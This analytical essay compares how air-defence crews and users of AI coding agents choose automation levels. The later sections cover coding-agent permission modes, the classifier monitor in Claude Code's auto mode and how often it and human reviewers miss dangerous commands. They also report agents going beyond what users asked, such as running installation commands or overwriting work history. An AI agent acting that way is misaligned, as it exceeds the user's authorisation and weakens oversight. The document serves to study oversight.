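The rate at which settings moved toward autonomy can't be calculated because no denominator, such as hours on watch or the number of attacks, is public. The roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the 2003 war would have logged about 43,000 hours in 30 days if all had been on watch continuously. Public accounts describe the setting during a few engagements and say in general terms that automatic operation was normal. For Phalanx, Bode and Watts report that more than 850 guns existed by 2017, but the table gives a setting for the gun on only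 two ships, *Stark* and *Jarrett*. The setting is also known for a third ship, *Vincennes*, whose working gun was in automatic with a hold on.

The cases also became public for reasons connected to their outcomes. Suppose that crews switched to automatic 200 times during raids, and that commanders tightened control 10 times after accidents. If one in fifty of the switches and half of the restrictions became public, the record would contain four moves toward autonomy and five toward human control. Those counts would resemble the table, even though the true ratio would be twenty to one. A navy might create this kind of bias by publicising its caution and keeping quiet about a crew that left the system on automatic to get some rest. Other assumptions about which cases become public would reverse the bias.

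Because of secrecy, the setting is unknown even in some famous accidents. Bode and Watts could not establish which mode the Buk battery that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 was using. For the airliner over Tehran, they think the Tor-M1 missile system was probably in manual mode, because its software should not have mistaken an airliner for a cruise missile. This guess is reasonable, but Patriot's software made a comparably bad mistake with a Tornado.

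Six of the eleven changes involve Patriot, and six involve American forces. The rest come from Britain, Israel, Ukraine and the customers of one South Korean company. The table includes no Russian or Chinese crews, although SIPRI found that Russia had produced eight types of automatic air defence. The changes are not independent, because several Patriot changes were reactions to earlier ones. Even if they were independent and drawn at random, a standard 95% interval for the share that moved toward autonomy would run from about 17% to 77%.

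### Records that would give a true rate

The most useful record would be a continuous log from every battery or ship in a force, including those where nothing happened. It would show the engagement mode, active doctrine statements, fire inhibits and weapons control status, with the time of each change. The hours in automatic mode divided by all hours on watch would give the share of time that crews left firing to the machine. The number of mode switches divided by the number of attacks would show how often an attack prompted a switch.

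To measure drift toward autonomy, an analyst would compare the settings at the start of each watch over several years, at similar levels of threat and friendly traffic. Otherwise, a force that moved from a quiet sea to the Red Sea might seem to have drifted even though its crews still followed the same rule.

Bode and Watts's argument, like Hawley's about poorly trained crews, depends on how many wrong recommendations operators reject. To measure that, the log would need to record each of the computer's recommendations, whether the operator accepted it, how long the operator took, and what the target turned out to be. Combat alone might produce too few wrong recommendations to measure the rejection rate, so exercises with planted errors would help.

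Militaries have collected some data on how operators use these settings. Patriot's computers saved part of it in 1991, and a modern system can presumably save far more. There is good reason to classify the details, because they would reveal how to overload or deceive a battery. Yearly totals for a whole force, released some years late, would reveal much less. Bode and Watts call on states to disclose their operating practices, and a sensible first figure to request would be the percentage of watch hours spent in automatic mode.

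## Experiments and surveys on how people choose a level of automation

Laboratory researchers can log every setting change a participant makes, but no military has published such a log. In several experiments, people changed settings sensibly when the work became harder. They also differed widely in which setting they preferred, for reasons unrelated to the task. Most participants were not soldiers, and in many of the studies most similar to weapon use, someone else chose the level of automation for them.

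### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The volunteers could work its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and could switch between the two at any time. The researchers introduced faults and tracked how each volunteer's trust in the controllers fell and recovered. In 1992 they proposed that people's choice between manual and automatic control depends on their trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand.

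Their follow-up experiment in 1994 supported this. People generally used a controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and took over when the reverse was true. A model built on trust, self-confidence and each person's own bias accounted for about 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. In simplified form, a person chooses automatic when

T − C + b > 0

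where T is trust in the machine, C is self-confidence and b is that person's standing preference for automation. Suppose an operator rates the controller at 7 out of 10 and their own skill at 6. With no bias, the operator leaves the controller on. If a fault lowers trust to 5, the operator takes over. A colleague with the same ratings but a bias of 2 would leave it on in both cases.

Trust and self-confidence are rough estimates of how often the machine and the person make mistakes. Unlike the expected-cost rule, T − C doesn't account for how many of the tracks are hostile or how bad each kind of mistake would be. If friendly traffic doubles, the machine is as trustworthy as before on any one track and the crew is as skilled, so a crew that chooses by trust would leave the setting alone. A crew using the expected-cost rule might lower it. When a raid arrives, a crew choosing by trust will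 raise the setting only if it notices that it can't keep up.

In two other experiments with a simulated process plant, operators based their trust in the automation mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Otherwise, their trust changed very little with experience.

Patriot's history fits this fairly well. Some units took back the firing decision soon after the phantom launches of 1991, even though these did little harm. During the drift toward automatic mode between the wars, trust in the system rose while crews' own skill at tracking aircraft declined. Both changes would increase T − C. The cost rule can also explain some of the drift, because ballistic missiles are faster than aircraft, so we can't tell from this history which account is better.

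It is hard to predict whether a particular crew will use automation. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), a widely used review, lists trust, workload and risk as influences on whether people turn automation on. It concludes that these influences interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is difficult to predict.

### Switching when the work gets harder

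Like William Rouse, the Dutch researchers De Greef and Arciszewski worry about overloaded people. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, they say that an operator who needs relief will probably neglect to ask for it.

In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) asked participants to keep a marker on target, manage resources and monitor several displays at once. Automating the marker task made participants slower but more accurate at monitoring, and better at managing resources. When participants with seven hours of training could switch the marker task between manual and automatic, they did so, and they performed better than when they had only manual or only automatic control.

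That result is about the best laboratory support for giving people a switch at all. Participants reported a lower workload while tracking was automatic, but they tired just as quickly. A crew that leaves its system on automatic to rest while still watching the screen may therefore get less rest than it expects.

Two Swiss-funded experiments tested people under stress from loud noise. Both used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which a person supervises a highly automated process and deals with faults. In the first, the researchers trained 36 people for three hours and tested them for four. Some participants set the level of automation themselves. For others, the computer changed it, either when certain events occurred or when the participant's performance dropped.

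None of the three arrangements produced clearly better performance. But the people who set the level of automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups, which may be because they knew the computer was assessing them.

The second experiment is more useful here because all 60 participants chose their own level. One group could change it freely, another was prompted to consider changing it, and a third was required to make a choice. Participants chose higher levels of automation under noise, which partly explains why the noise did them less harm. This response to stress is consistent with the theory that overloaded crews will choose more automation.

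The group that had to choose did marginally better than the other two. This hints that people left to themselves reconsider the setting slightly too rarely, though a marginal advantage in one experiment is weak evidence. If the same is true of weapon crews, a captain might do well to ask the watch at fixed times which setting it wants, instead of relying only on someone to bring it up.

### What a switch costs

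*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments the US Air Force ran on how one person could supervise several drones. In one experiment, participants could change the level of automation for image analysis at any time by making a selection in an on-screen window. In other trials, the computer changed the level according to how well participants were doing.

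Participants spent slightly longer on the images when they had to manage the level of automation themselves, but they were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes in a separate task. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that deciding what to delegate may itself keep people alert. If the improvement is real, switching modes has a benefit that the cost rule leaves out.

Whether switching levels saves time depends on the size of the job. If each change takes c seconds and the higher level saves g seconds per item, switching up and back saves time only if more than 2c/g items arrive in between. For example, if each change takes four seconds and the higher level saves two seconds per image, a participant needs more than four images to gain anything. In the earlier air defence example, each change takes 10 seconds, and automatic mode cuts an engagement from 45 seconds to 5. The two changes take 20 seconds,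 but automatic mode saves 40 seconds on the first missile alone. Staying at one level may therefore be sensible in a laboratory but not in a raid.

Very frequent mode changes are a problem even when the person doesn't have to make them. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995), pilots monitored systems and managed fuel by hand while a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic at fixed intervals, the shortest of them 15 seconds. Inagaki based a warning that very short cycles disrupt performance on this study. A badly designed automatic trigger might change an air defence system's mode every 15 seconds, though no crew would do so on purpose.

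Operators can also become confused about what the machine is currently set to do. In two of the Air Force experiments, participants first assigned new imaging jobs to the drones and then replanned the drones' routes. They worked faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. With mixed levels, some participants acted on a false belief about which parts the computer was handling.

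The tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers "to ready" in 2003 seems to have made the same kind of mistake, at least in Hawley's account. The experiments are also a reason for caution about fine-grained settings. Aegis doctrine can treat cruise missiles and aircraft differently, but the crew then has to remember how it treats each. Preparing and testing the doctrine statements beforehand presumably reduces the problem.

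Airline pilots have similar trouble. Wesley Olson, a US Air Force major, reviewed research on airliner cockpits in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001). In one study he cites, more than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it, and far fewer involved taking manual control. This suggests that a weapon crew in crowded airspace may find it harder to narrow the target criteria during a raid than to leave automatic mode altogether, even though narrowing the criteria is often the better response.

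Olson also cites a review of decisions under time pressure, which found that people use less information and tend to stick to one strategy. This suggests that operators will seldom change modes once an attack has begun, even when calculations favor switching.

### When the computer does the switching

If people are slow to switch levels, designers can let the computer switch for them. In the first Air Force experiment on this, the computer raised the level of automation when a participant's performance fell and was supposed to lower it later. Participants performed better with this system than with a fixed level, and they preferred it. But the computer raised the level more often than it lowered it, because the automation improved people's results and so made it harder for them to meet the criteria for going back down. The rule therefore tended to keep them at a high level, where complacency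 is more likely.

This is a small-scale example of unintended drift, which the researchers corrected by making it easier for the level to fall than to rise. Commanders who judge a setting by how well the crew performs under it could make the same mistake, because good results in automatic mode mostly show how well the machine works, not whether the crew still needs it.

In a later experiment with 24 people, the level of automation changed with performance for half of them and with the passage of time for the rest. The two groups did not perform significantly differently, which raises doubt about tying the level to performance. Any occasional change may make people more alert, whether or not it comes at the right moment. The sample was small and the performance-based group had more changes, so Ruff and Calhoun recommend a better-matched test before drawing that conclusion.

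The Dutch naval researchers defined who has authority more carefully. In their system, the computer always produces its own assessment of each track, and the level of automation determines how that assessment is used.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its view if the operator asks | Manual mode with an aid |
| Consent | Alerts the operator when the two views differ | Between manual and semi-automatic |
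| Veto | Acts on its own view and alerts the operator, who can intervene | Automatic mode |
| System | Takes over the task entirely | Automatic mode without an alert |

The levels of automation apply to particular tracks and tasks, so the computer can take over the easy tracks and leave the officer the difficult ones. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes a system in which the user sets a lower and an upper limit in advance through "working agreements", and the computer can change the level only within those limits. This resembles an Aegis captain's doctrine, except that the computer also decides when to change level.

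In de Greef and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), eight naval officers worked in a realistic simulator with and without a system that moved work to the computer at busy moments. The overall efficiency effect was 60%, and 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no bad side effects. The effect is large, but the group was small. The study is evidence that shifting work this way can help, but it does not show that officers would have made the same changes themselves.

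The system has a second trigger that depends on distance rather than workload. The computer intervenes if a hostile missile comes within a set range and nobody has engaged it, or if a track comes close and nobody has identified it. This trigger works even if nobody feels overloaded or worried, which would have mattered on *Stark*, where the officers had time to act but did not think they were under attack.

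### Officers who did not feel overloaded

The Dutch work included runs in which the level of automation stayed fixed. De Greef and Arciszewski first tested 18 students, who had to classify and identify every aircraft and ship within 38 nautical miles and defend their own ship. Across three scenarios, the number of tracks rose from 9 to 19 to 34, and the number behaving in a hostile way rose from 1 to 7 to 16. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose as expected.

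The researchers then tested four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes. Some involved conventional air and surface warfare, and others involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. The smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks. In these scenarios, the sailors responded more slowly and left more tracks unexamined, but they did not rate their workload as higher.

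De Greef and Arciszewski think the sailors kept their effort comfortable by doing less of the job. They concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of leaving distant tracks unidentified. One sailor admitted that his rating should have been at the maximum much of the time, because he had not finished the work. This is reasonable on a real eight-hour watch, since nobody knows how long the effort will have to last. The test had only eight participants, so it could also have missed a real difference in workload.

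The cost rule compares a crew that does the whole job with a machine that does the whole job, so it does not account for an overloaded crew that does only part of the job without saying so. The sailors did not feel that they needed a higher level of automation, so they might not have chosen one even if they had been free to. The problem may be even worse in trained crews than in students, because students have no practised way of deciding what to ignore.

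### Giving consent or keeping a veto

Laboratory experiments represent semi-automatic mode as consent, in which the operator approves each action, and automatic mode as veto, in which the operator can stop bad ones. In an Air Force experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The researchers set the level of automation to manual control, consent or veto. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others. Participants performed clearly better with consent than with either of the other levels.

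Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* (2000), asking whether they preferred automation that acts only with their consent, automation that acts unless they veto it, or full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference moved toward a veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

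Those exceptions are close to what the cost rule recommends. Waiting for approval is a bigger drawback when time is short, and a mistake does less harm when the task is less critical, much as a ship can automate its chaff more freely than its guns. The pilots seem to have understood this trade-off. Of those surveyed, 78.2% also said that automation had surprised them at some point.

People don't always choose the level the pilots said they would. Ruff and Calhoun report that when Air Force participants could set the level themselves, their choice correlated very strongly with extraversion. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, where they only had to respond if they wanted to veto a recommendation. Less extraverted people chose the middle level, where nothing happened without their consent. Everyone did the same task, so the difference can't have come from the number of images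 or the consequences of a mistake.

This evidence is too weak to justify selecting missile officers by personality test. The summary does not give the number of participants, and a related experiment in the same series had only 12. That experiment compared many personality measures with many results, so some strong correlations will appear by chance. However, the finding agrees with the bias term in Lee and Moray's model. If it holds for captains, two ships with the same orders in the same waters could have different usual settings because they had different captains.

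Comparing the pilots with the drone operators has limits, because the pilots described how they would like an airliner to work, while the drone operators sorted images in a simulator. To test properly whether people choose the level of automation they say they prefer, researchers would need to ask people for their preference, then count how often the same people choose that level during a task.

Pilots who want the power to consent before the computer acts may not use it well when they get it. In another simulator experiment, 30 professional pilots flew eight descents, each with a conflict hidden in an air traffic clearance or in how the computer carried it out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the computer proceed, especially under time pressure. The crew that fired at the Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position.

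### Surveys of cadets and the public

The better surveys of military trust in AI measure what people do in a given situation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to reconcile the finding that people often trust machines too much with the finding that they become wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

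In results published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn report that people's reliance on an algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the description of the adviser made it sound competent.

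If soldiers follow the same curve, a short course on AI could be worse than none, because it might make wary soldiers overconfident. The Patriot crews of 2003 may have been near the overconfident point on that curve.

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did much better than the public on the same kind of task. Defense One (2026) reports that they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to accept mistaken advice. The researchers tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the nine-country experiment.

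Training may explain the difference, since West Point had made people and machines its theme for that academic year. But the public had taken the test at least two years earlier, before most people had much experience with chatbots confidently giving wrong answers. The cadets are also a highly selected group. A fairer comparison would test cadets before and after the course, alongside civilian students of the same age.

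This experiment comes closer than most to measuring the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, which is needed to test Hawley's claim about poorly trained crews. It does not measure which setting people would choose. A cadet who is good at catching bad advice might reasonably choose either semi-automatic mode, to use that skill, or automatic mode with a veto.

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports a 2019 survey of officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Canberra Times article *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* puts the number surveyed at 800. Respondents rated how willing they would be to join a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", in scenarios where the robots had different amounts of independence. For the most independent robots, most respondents answered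 "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling".

The question did not ask about modes, so the answers don't show that the cadets preferred semi-automatic mode. A person may not want to walk beside an armed robot but still be glad that the ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles. The word "robots" probably also made the cadets think of machines that move around with soldiers, and fear being shot by one. To find out which mode respondents prefer, a survey would have to describe a threat, a time limit and the aircraft nearby, and then ask which setting they would select.

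Other items in Galliott and Wyatt's research are more practical. One concerns "a means to confirm that the robot has understood my input or command", and another a way to find out "the robot's level of confidence in decisions that will drive its actions". Either feature could change which setting a sensible crew selects. If the Patriot crew's screen had shown that the computer had low confidence in its classification of the Tornado, they might have used more of their minute to check.

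One question on responsibility reads, "Rank the following from most responsible (1) to somewhat responsible (7)." Because the lowest rank is still "somewhat responsible," respondents couldn't say that any of the seven had no responsibility. Fear of blame may affect which mode a crew chooses, but answers to this question can't be used to measure how strongly.

Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, argue that the academy's cadets deserve attention because their generation will be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically. That may be true of mobile robots, but air defence crews have had automatic modes since the 1980s. A survey of people who have used those modes would be more informative about how crews choose.

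### From volunteers to crews under fire

People respond to what happens after they choose a level of automation. They switched levels in Harris's experiment and benefited from it, and they chose more automation under noise. There is also evidence that people have persistent personal preferences, and some evidence that they feel pressure to stay at their current level once time is short. It is harder to tell whether people switch as often as they should, because none of these studies worked out the best moment for each change and compared it with what participants did. The closest evidence is the small advantage of forced choice, which suggests that people switch slightly too little.

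Laboratory experiments are better for identifying why operators change the level of automation than for predicting how often they will. Trust, self-confidence and fatigue probably affect crews in some form too. But how often participants switch in a four-hour session depends heavily on its design, and researchers include frequent faults so that they can measure the response. An aid that is right 95% of the time is wrong once in 20 cases, while Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 coalition sorties in 2003. Seeing a mistake gives a participant a fresh reason to take over, but a crew could serve for years without seeing one, so experiments may well exaggerate how readily crews would switch to a lower level of automation.

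Experiments with volunteers may also exaggerate how readily crews would switch to a higher level of automation, because a volunteer who tries automatic mode doesn't risk killing a friendly pilot or facing a board of inquiry. But volunteers also don't face an incoming missile, which would give a real crew a strong reason to switch. Loud noise causes stress but not that kind of fear, and it is hard to guess which difference matters more.

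The volunteers chose their own settings, whereas an Aegis captain activates doctrine for the whole ship and a Patriot crew follows its unit's procedures. A person's trust in the machine affects the setting only if they have the authority to change it. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to the behavior of captains and the people who write procedures than to that of console operators, although nearly all the participants resembled the operators.

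Using professional participants does not by itself solve these problems. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2014) had twelve professional pilots identify targets, select weapons and release them in a simulator while also tracking and monitoring other things. The task is unusually close to an engagement, but Hancock assigned the level of automation, so the experiment can't show which level the pilots would have chosen. Among the experiments here that let people choose, the largest had 60 participants, compared with 1,053 testers in an experiment on AI coding agents.

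A navy could run a much better study with equipment it already has. It could put qualified crews in a simulator such as the one at Dahlgren, let them choose the settings, and vary the number of missiles and the number of friendly aircraft separately over several long watches. Most of the watches would have to be uneventful. If crews raised the automation level when missiles came but failed to lower it when friendly traffic grew, that would be good evidence that they choose settings based on trust and workload and neglect the base rate.

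## What users of AI coding agents select

A coding agent is an AI program that reads a software project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes a task. The companies that make these agents can see which settings their users choose, and some publish totals, which no military has done for its crews. By early 2026, experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, let it work without any approvals in over 40% of sessions. Most of the published figures come from companies measuring their own products, but a few independent studies address the same questions.

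### From approving each action to bypassing all checks

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, changes two of them, downloads a missing package and runs the tests. The permission settings determine which of these steps must wait for the user's approval.

On the strictest setting, which Claude Code calls Manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before almost every step that could change something. Its permission prompt shows the command and a short description of it. A weapon in semi-automatic mode similarly prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it.

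Many prompts also offer the answer "yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing this for a shell command (a line of text that can start any program on the computer) saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. Users can also write rules by hand, including rules that make the agent ask every time or that block an action entirely. A rule's wording determines how much the agent can do without asking. A rule that allows the command "npm test" lets the agent run a project's tests, while one that allows anything beginning with "python" lets it run any program it has just written, which in practice permits almost anything.

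In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides in the user's place whether to allow most of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

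Bypass mode runs actions with no permission prompts and no classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules forbidding an action still apply, and Claude Code still normally asks before deleting something like the user's whole home directory. In a terminal, this prompt has a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers, whereas Patriot's countdown in automatic mode ended in a launch. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only on isolated machines where the agent can't do damage.

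Claude Code has a few other modes. One lets the agent edit project files freely but still prompts the user before most commands. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan, which the user approves or sends back before any editing starts. Another mode shows no prompts but blocks everything that would have needed one, so an agent running without prompts doesn't necessarily have much autonomy.

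### Two separate controls in Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two permission controls for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits what the agent's commands can reach, such as which folders they can write to and whether they can use the internet. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for permission. With the usual settings, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to go outside it or use the network.

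| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approve nearly every change | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox, approval on request |
| Let routine edits through | Accept-edits mode | Project-folder sandbox, approval on request |
| Let a second model decide | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| No prompts, but fixed limits | "Don't ask" mode with a list of allowed actions | Sandbox with approvals turned off |
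| No prompts and few or no limits | Bypass mode | Full access |

The rows match only roughly. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it works independently of the permission mode. A Codex user on the usual settings may see far fewer prompts than a Claude Code user in Manual mode and still give the agent access to less of the computer. Ranking the two groups by how often they click "yes" would therefore be a mistake.

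OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls that setting "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and another agent answers requests to leave it. Codex also used to have a stricter approval policy, "untrusted", which asked before every command that could change anything, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired this policy on 20 August 2026.

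### More automatic approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reported that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval more often than new users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to turn on automatic approval themselves.

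Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because users who turn off approval prompts can object only by interrupting. Users who approve every step can object at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Anthropic gives much the same explanation.

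As the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to 9%. If each mode has a fixed interruption rate, and shares of sessions are treated as shares of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of automatic turns and only 1% of the others to produce that rise. That gap looks too large for the setting alone to explain. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering, and have a better sense of when to step in.

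Anthropic plausibly interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring", but users mostly interrupt for reasons other than danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, sorted by Anthropic's own model, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real sessions, includes a typical case. A user asked for a change to a project's README file (its introductory notes), and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. This kind of interruption keeps the work on course, but it can't prevent a harmful first command because the agent has already started.

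It is also unclear how far the February figures show drift. The study covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start than people who opened the program twice a week. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to follow individual users from their first session to their 750th.

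### The figures from August 2026

Anthropic published a second set of figures in its August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and used them to argue for the new default.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Active command-line users who had written a standing permission for shell commands | 49.5% |
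| Users who had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |

The standing permissions may matter more than the bypass sessions because they are harder to notice. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow all commands for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one, and in the second, about half did. Either way, many people whose screens showed Manual mode had given up most of its protection.

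*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every command that began with "python". One person's rules allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself with all checks off. OpenAI studies AI safety, so these employees seem unlikely to have been unaware of the risk. The researchers blame frustration with constant prompts to approve mundane actions.

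The share of Claude Code users with a standing shell permission was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. This is probably the closest thing to drift in the published data. But a rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, so the share within a fixed group of users will tend to rise even if nobody's attitude changes. New users joining would lower the share.

The August figures can't be read as a continuation of the February trend because they measure something different. The 25% is the share of sessions that began in bypass mode, while the earlier 20% and 40% are rates of full automatic approval at different levels of experience.

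### Reading an approval rate

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many people click "yes" by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts contain one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts, and someone who approves without reading would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 prompts in 1,000, and those 30 could include all 10 dangerous commands or none of them.

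Automated reviewers don't get bored, yet they approve requests about as often as people, whose rate is 97%. OpenAI's Auto-review approved around 99% of the requests it judged, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, from the maker of the code editor Cursor, reports a block rate of about 4% for the company's own classifier. The three products send different actions for review, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a reviewer can examine every request and still have an approval rate in the high nineties.

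However, users who write standing permissions remove many of the routine prompts, so the actions that still need approval should be somewhat riskier than the agent's actions as a whole. A careful reviewer ought to refuse more of them.

The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't settle the matter either, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a better one. The button for it is labelled "No, keep planning". People also care more about plans than about the commands that carry them out. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Someone who rejects two plans in five and hardly any commands may be inattentive to commands, or may not mind which ones the agent uses. The comparison does show that people sometimes reject what the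 agent proposes.

Asking users directly provides better evidence. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal that an agent deleted a folder or exposed a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than the others. Awareness didn't make the respondents careful, though perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts.

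The survey may understate the problem because the researchers removed 251 responses that were completed too quickly. Some of those were probably fraudulent, but a real developer who rushes through a questionnaire might also rush through permission prompts.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

The share of dangerous commands that people stop is a much better measure than the approval rate, and Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it called a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it did not cause anything dangerous to run.

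The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands fall under each combination of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

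The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (right-hand column), or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. This is presumably because the same commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

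Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Laboratory studies of people watching displays where little happens have found similar lapses. The decline fits the idea that prompts wear people out, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, and it doesn't say whether it did. If the position depended on how a session went, testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt more often, and they may have been less careful from the start.

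### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it chose which results to publish. It is reassuring that a vendor ran the sessions and that the numbers are detailed enough to check against each other, but Anthropic decided what counted as a clearly dangerous command.

A bigger problem is that the testers had no real stake in the outcome. They weren't working on their own projects, and losing files in a temporary test environment wouldn't have hurt them. Some may have read and understood the dangerous command but approved it because the files didn't matter to them. They were also being paid for a coding task, so refusing a step might have seemed like getting in the way. Developers with years of work on the machine have much more reason to read commands before approving them. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for a careful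 developer at work, though no one knows by how much.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment can estimate how often people in general catch such a command, to within about two percentage points, but it can't distinguish a few very vigilant testers from many who were vigilant now and then. It doesn't cover subtler dangers either, such as deleting the right kind of file in the wrong place.

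It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming, which matters because people who don't recognise a command are unlikely to see that it is dangerous. The announcement calls them "professional testers", but the caption of its chart, reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them "developers".

The classifier's 89% also needs checking, since a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, so it wasn't simply blocking everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the classifier missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.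 For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

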